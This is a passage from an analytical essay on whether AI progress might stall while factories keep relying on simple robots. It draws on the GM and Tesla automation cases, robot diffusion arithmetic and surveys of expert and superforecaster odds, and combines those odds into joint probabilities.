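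The study is a limited guide to adaptive robots. Its long-run gains come from firms that survived, and firms that adopted AI badly may have closed. The AI of 2017 to 2021 also mostly analysed data or inspected products, which is quite different from handling parts. A robot that takes over one worker's station might disrupt a plant less than software that changes how the whole plant schedules its work, or it might disrupt the plant more, because a failing robot stops the line.

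### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s. Its chairman, Roger Smith, hoped robots would help it catch up with Japanese car makers. The company's Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. The press reported that robots sprayed paint on one another and fitted the wrong parts, and that lines stopped for hours while technicians looked for software errors.

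At the same time, General Motors ran a plant with Toyota in Fremont, California, that used much less automation. In *The Machine That Changed the World*, Womack, Jones and Roos (1990) report that a car took 19 hours of assembly work at Fremont and 31 at the General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and that the Fremont cars had a third as many defects. Toyota's methods made workers responsible for finding and fixing problems and didn't depend on advanced robots.

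Framingham was an old plant and wasn't highly automated, so this comparison doesn't measure the harm that robots did. It shows that General Motors could have gained a great deal from better organisation before buying any robots. Hamtramck shows that a rich company can install hundreds of robots and still fail to get reliable production from them. But its robots were simple and often couldn't detect when something was wrong. An adaptive robot might detect that it was holding the wrong part, so Hamtramck is weaker evidence about how such robots would perform. Car makers also kept buying robots, including about 126,000 in 2024.

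Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and had similar trouble there. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned a highly automated line that would make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In the last three months of that year, Tesla made only 2,425 in total. Musk blamed an early delay at the Nevada battery plant on an integration contractor and said Tesla had to rewrite the software. At Fremont, Tesla removed a complicated conveyor system, hired more workers and put up another assembly line in a tent. It reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June 2018, and Musk admitted that Tesla had automated too much.

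One Tesla robot was supposed to lay soft fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but even with a camera system it couldn't pick up the mats reliably. Tesla eventually tested cars without the mats, found that they made no useful difference and removed them from the design. Handling soft mats is still hard for robots, but Tesla could have avoided the problem by checking first whether the mats were needed.

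Tesla's problems delayed it by about six months, which is short compared with the decades some people expect diffusion to take. A company can try too much automation, retreat and try again within one product's life. Tesla also had a new car, a new line and new suppliers at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the delay the robots caused. Both cases became famous because they went badly. Factories that automated one station at a time without trouble rarely made the news, so these cases don't show how often automation fails.

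### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption and diffusion. Laboratories can invent quickly, but firms, workers and regulators take longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so a technology they call "normal" can still be important.

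Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. They gained little. Productivity rose much more after they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines to suit the flow of work and trained people to work in the new layout.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to test a system on a small scale, learn from its failures and then expand, as they have done with self-driving cars. Developers can't simply skip this stage when AI improves, because some failures only appear in use.

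If their argument is right, factories could go on using mostly simple robots for decades even if frontier AI keeps improving. The argument is strongest when a new technology is useful only after a firm reorganises around it. Supporters of adaptive robots hope this won't be necessary, because a robot that can work at a person's station, with the same bins and tools, needs fewer changes to the factory than an electric motor did. If a robot could learn the bracket job in a day without new trays or fixtures, the history of electrification would be a poor guide. Present robots still need a lot of preparation, so I think that history is still useful for now.

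### What could make it faster

Software can spread much faster than machines. When one robot learns to handle a new clip, its maker can copy the skill to every compatible robot overnight. If general-purpose software like Skild's runs on arms from established makers, factories might be able to upgrade robots they already own instead of waiting to replace them.

Suppose adaptive robots' share of sales rises by 5 points a year from 2027, and factories also upgrade 5% of their remaining simple robots every year. With 7% growth and a 12-year life, adaptive robots would reach half the stock in just under 12 years, three years sooner than without upgrades. It is hard to say whether 5% is realistic. An old arm may need cameras, a force sensor, a new gripper and a controller that can correct its movements many times a second, followed by a new safety assessment. This isn't worth paying for if the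 arm makes the same weld all day.

Cheaper robots would help too, but the robot is only part of the cost of a factory station. Factories install a record $16.7 billion worth of industrial robots a year, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). Divided by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, that comes to about $31,000 each. If a station needs another $70,000 of equipment and engineering, halving the price of the robot makes the whole station only about 15% cheaper.

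Low-cost robots have already attracted customers who had never used a robot. These robots also wear out sooner, which could speed up turnover. If robots lasted five years and annual growth were 7%, half of those in use would be adaptive little more than two years after all sales switched to adaptive models. Factories would have to pay for replacements more often, but they would get newer technology each time.

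Labour shortages give factories another reason to automate. The IFR expects ageing populations to increase demand for robots in the coming years, especially where firms move production back to countries with high wages. But shortages don't always lead to more installations. Japan and South Korea both have ageing populations, yet Japan installed 19% fewer robots in 2025, and South Korea's installations have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019. Both countries already have many robots, and they may have automated most of the jobs that simple robots can do. If so, their factories would probably be among the first to buy adaptive robots.

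China is the country most likely to change the world figures. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The IFR's president credits China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The number of robots per factory worker in China rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the strategy, because Chinese car and electronics makers were growing quickly.

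The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Even without a sudden jump in demand, China buys so many robots that its choices could have a large effect on the world's stock. If every robot sold in China from 2027 were adaptive and every robot sold elsewhere were simple, half the world's stock would be adaptive after a little more than nine years, assuming sales grow by 7% a year everywhere and robots last 12 years.

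A government can also push factories to buy robots before the robots work well. Subsidies for humanoids might give developers the data and experience they need to make adaptive robots, or might fill factories with machines that do less than the workers they were meant to replace. The IFR's installation figures wouldn't show which outcome had occurred, because an idle robot counts as much as one that works all day.

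## What odds do forecasters give, and how far can they be trusted?

Most of the forecasts below are about when AI will match people at mental work, and a few are about robots. None covers whether AI will stall while factories still run on simple robots. The OECD attached no probabilities to its scenarios. Anyone who wants the odds of both happening together has to combine separate forecasts.

### A survey with robots in every scenario

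*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that most closely matches this question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey polled 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", named for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Each person divided 100% probability among three scenarios for the end of 2030.

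| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software work | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all five-day jobs | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as quickly as people | Can assist in any home or factory in the world |
| Economists (average) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
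| Superforecasters (average) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public (average) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

An ability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It doesn't matter whether anyone has adopted it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, includes a slow scenario in which advanced factories have machines for "specific, repetitive tasks that require precision but little adaptability", almost the same words as in the UK government's Slow Burn scenario. This scenario isn't a stall. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI, so people who expect much less can't express their view. They would have to choose "slow" as the nearest match, along with people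 who expect years of steady improvement. The percentage for "slow" is therefore at best an upper limit on the chance of a stall. Superforecasters who give "slow" 45% might put the chance of a stall at 30% or 2%.

The scenarios also combine software and robots. Karger and colleagues told respondents that some abilities might advance faster than others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fit best overall. Someone who expects AI to do almost all five-day software jobs while robots can barely unload a dishwasher might well choose "moderate", and that person's doubts about robots would not show up in the results.

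Individual forecasts also vary widely around the averages. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. One superforecaster, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, gave 3% to slow progress, 48% to moderate and 49% to rapid on equivalent questions in February 2026. Karger and colleagues didn't specifically recruit robot makers or factory engineers, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey.

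LEAP's own figures are easy to misread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first surveys, of 339 experts. The scenario question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the average answer for "rapid" was 23%. An expert could give that answer either because they were sure 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and corrected the wording after readers complained, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

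### Why a late date isn't a forecast of a stall

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

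Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. So the median expert thinks AGI probably won't exist by 2050, but that doesn't imply a stall, because AI could improve every year until then and still fall short of a top professional in a few occupations. The definition of AGI also leaves out physical work, so AGI could arrive in 2035 while factory robots stayed simple.

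Short-range forecasts are more informative about a stall. The same survey asked about METR's time horizon for software at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or about one doubling every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Together, these forecasts imply that the horizon would double only about once every three years after 2026. The medians come from separate questions and may not match any one person's view, but they suggest that many experts expect a sharp slowdown in software. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the public by 2037.

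In the largest survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. A survey a year earlier had given 2060. "Every task" includes manual work, so this date is more relevant to a general robot operator than LEAP's is. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. The review attributes the 69-year gap between the two dates partly to the time needed for deployment. But the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases, so much of the gap probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

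AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. We can learn little about pauses, wars or financial crashes from forecasts with such conditions. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within a few years, 30% for a slower path reaching that point before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades without it. These odds apply "absent a major pause", and their author says they can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. If there were a 25% chance of a pause long enough to rule out the fast path, the chance of that path would fall from 40% to 30%, but estimating the chance of such a pause would require a forecast of politics and accidents.

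80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate coding around 2027 to 2030 and to surpass experts at nearly all mental work one to three years later. In their 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman put the automation of all mental work in 2034 or 2035, and one of them gave a 90% range that starts in 2027 and ends between 2045 and 2050. They imagined robot production taking off only after mental work is automated, with hundreds of millions of robots or more by 2038. So even people who expect very rapid progress can expect most factories in the early 2030s to rely on people and simple robots.

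### What the robot questions measure

Forecasts about robots mostly concern prices, jobs and numbers of machines. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 112 forecasters together gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will go on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Some humanoids already cost less than that, so the uncertain part is the learning. A single product would count, even if it worked slowly and was used only in a few homes. Someone could therefore accept the 74% forecast and still think it 95% likely that most factory robots will remain simple.

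Metaculus' best-known question about general AI includes a manual test. Besides passing tests of conversation, knowledge and coding, the system must be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. That is closer to the suspension plant's work, but a robot could pass by building one car slowly, whereas the plant needs hundreds of brackets fitted per shift.

Another Metaculus question is how much US employment of labourers and movers will have changed from its 2025 level by 2027, 2030 and 2035. The professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree about robots. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy. Nathan Metzger thinks it "nearly inevitable" that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse workers before 2030. Yann Riviere points out that replacing seven million workers would take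 very many robots, however capable.

Employment measures robot skill only indirectly. Conveyors and simple arms can eliminate jobs without adaptive robots, and a boom in online shopping can create jobs while robots improve.

The largest robot forecasts count machines. Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026), which adds that no forecast can fully model the technical, legal and economic hurdles. Manufacturers made just over 20,000 humanoids in 2025. If roughly that many were in use, the number would have to grow by about 41% a year for 35 years to reach 3 billion. The total also wouldn't measure how much engineering each robot needed before it could start a new job.

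### How to combine the two halves

Since no survey gives the joint odds, a forecaster needs three numbers: the chance that AI stalls, the chance that simple robots dominate if it does, and the chance that they dominate if it doesn't. Illustrative values are 20%, 95% and 60%. The last two reflect the idea that a stall would probably limit robots' abilities, while continued AI progress might or might not improve them.

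The chance of a stall with simple robots is 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%. The chance of simple robots without a stall is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%. Simple robots therefore dominate in 67% of cases, but most of those cases don't involve a stall.

Suppose the forecaster later learns that simple robots dominate. The chance that AI has stalled rises from 20% to 0.19 / 0.67, or 28%. Simple robots are weak evidence of a stall because they are common without one. Adaptive robots would be much stronger evidence against a stall. They dominate in 33% of all cases but coincide with a stall in only 1% of all cases, so learning that they dominate would cut the chance of a stall from 20% to 0.01 / 0.33, or 3%.

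The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Simple robots dominate | Stall and simple robots | Chance of a stall after seeing simple robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 19% | 28% |
| 3% chance of a stall | 61% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance of a stall | 64% | 10% | 15% |
| 40% chance of a stall | 74% | 38% | 51% |
| Simple robots dominate in 70% of stalls | 62% | 14% | 23% |
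| Simple robots dominate in 30% of other cases | 43% | 19% | 44% |
| Simple robots dominate in 90% of other cases | 91% | 19% | 21% |

The full scenario can't be more likely than a stall, so a forecaster who gives a stall 3% can't give the full scenario more than 3%. That forecaster can still think simple robots are likely. Raising the chance of a stall from 10% to 40% adds only about ten points to the overall chance of simple robots, whereas raising the chance of simple robots without a stall from 30% to 90% adds 48 points. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that respondents forecasting economic growth and employment disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

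The date and the definition also matter. If "dominate" means that most installed robots are simple, then simple robots will almost certainly dominate in 2030 whether or not AI stalls, because even if all sales switched to adaptive robots in 2027, adaptive robots wouldn't make up half the stock until late 2031. Seeing simple robots dominate in 2030 would therefore leave the chance of a stall at 20%. A forecast about newly installed robots would be more informative.

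The chance that simple robots dominate also depends on what causes the stall. A financial crash would probably hit robot companies as well, so simple robots might dominate in 98% of such cases. If the cause is a limit on what models can learn from text, robot developers might still be able to progress using their own data, so the figure might be closer to 70%. If the two causes are equally likely, the average is 84%, and the joint chance of a stall and simple robots dominating falls from 19% to about 17%.

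### Who has been right so far?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI on digital tasks. In LEAP, the public's median forecast was that METR's 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and the expert median was only slightly higher, at 3.4 hours. METR published a value of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Based on earlier benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

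In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million. 80,000 Hours counts one as solved by October 2026. This suggests that the experts expected mathematics to take AI much longer, though an early result doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong.

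People who expect rapid progress have also underestimated it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours author predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 AI had nearly reached the maximum score. Sevilla and Edelman thought it likely that AI would do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, and that forecast now looks cautious too.

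Robot companies, by contrast, have tended to be too optimistic. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand Optimus humanoids that year. A year later he said the robot was still in research and development and wasn't doing a significant amount of factory work. Other forecasts are too vague to score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world", but industrial robots such as welding arms already do that.

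A correct forecast of robot production can also mislead about how much work the robots do. Humanoid production rose tenfold in 2025, from fewer than 2,000 to more than 20,000, but real-world use grew by only 10%, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*. Most of the robots went to research, data collection and similar uses.

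Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Many give the earliest year he thought something might happen. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and called this "so much harder than most people imagine" (quoted in Hiltzik 2026, *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*).

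Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he had missed eight years earlier. Later that year, he retired the original tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). Few dates remained, and he wrote that many technologies had gone in directions nobody had expected.

This record is better evidence that Brooks resists hype than that he can predict when a breakthrough will come. Most new products don't arrive in any given year, so a forecast of "no earlier than 2030" looks right every year until 2030, and we learn little from it before then. Brooks also grades his own predictions. Robots have used keys without a sense of touch, which challenges his broader argument but doesn't yet contradict his dates for widely available robot hands.

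The forecasts Brooks added in 2025 will be a harder test. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects robots in real use to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. Rapid progress could prove him wrong before then. In his company's copy of *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he proposes judging self-driving cars by how often people have to intervene, a measure that would suit factories too.

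Forecasters who correct for past errors should therefore be wary of applying the same correction to software and robots. Past forecasts underestimated digital progress, which is a reason to lower the odds of an early AI stall. The missed production targets are a reason to raise the odds that factories will depend on simple robots. But these are a few well-known cases, and there are exceptions. For example, robots completed most of the household tasks that Benjie Holson set in IEEE Spectrum far sooner than he expected.

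### Where each method fails

Extending a trend has worked well for forecasting software in recent years. 80,000 Hours starts from AI that can do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability and expects month-long tasks in 2028. A month of work is about 167 hours, or almost six doublings from three hours. That takes just under two years at four months per doubling, but a pace of seven months would move the date to early 2030. This method can't predict a stall, which is a break in the trend, though it can show that AI hasn't stalled yet. Robots have hardly any trend to extend, since nobody has published a long data series on how much engineering a new factory job requires.

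Experts can consider things that haven't yet appeared in a trend, such as a coming law or a new kind of touch sensor. But their answers change quickly and depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking when AI could do every occupation instead of every task moved the date by decades, and the date for every task moved 13 years between two surveys a year apart. Collecting more opinions doesn't remove all the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Superforecasters have proved their accuracy mainly on political questions that resolve within a year or so, which is weak evidence that they can forecast what factories will do in the 2030s.

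When there is little direct evidence, history can provide a starting estimate. In about 70 years, AI research has had two major slumps, one in the 1970s and one beginning in the late 1980s. If a new slump were equally likely to start in any year, the chance of one starting in the next four years would be about 11%. But the past slumps were mainly collapses in funding and confidence. Research continued, and some ideas from the 1970s and 1980s later became the basis of modern AI. The field also earned very little then, whereas frontier AI companies now have revenue of about $100 billion a year. These differences make 11% a rough first guess at best.

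Another problem with the OECD's comparison with aircraft is that it fits factory robots better than frontier AI. Airliners settled at about 500 knots, even though Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, because faster flight cost too much for most airlines. Similarly, laboratories could build adaptive robots, but most factories found simple ones cheaper. A forecaster who has already decided that AI will stall can also easily choose aircraft as the comparison. Choosing computer chips, which improved for decades, would lead to the opposite conclusion.

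Brooks uses history to forecast adoption. He argues that getting a technology to work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that technologies that reshaped the economy took more than 50 years of large-scale deployment. This is a good reason to doubt that factories will replace most workers by 2035. It is weaker evidence about whether engineers will build an adaptive robot by then, and no evidence about whether frontier AI will stall.

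Models of inputs forecast AI progress from what it needs, such as chips, electricity and researchers. They are the best way to anticipate a slowdown before it shows up in test results, but their conclusions can depend on one uncertain assumption. For example, Sevilla and Edelman thought better algorithms come mainly from large experiments. If so, when growth in computing power falls to a tenth of its present rate, algorithmic progress would slow about as much. If researchers don't need large experiments, AI that automates their work could cause an extremely rapid acceleration, even with the same chip supply.

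*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot production from the growth of comparable products, the time needed to build factories and the supply of components. It assumes that robots become able to do most manual tasks. Its approach can therefore estimate how long factories would wait for enough capable robots once somebody had designed one, but not how likely anybody is to design one.
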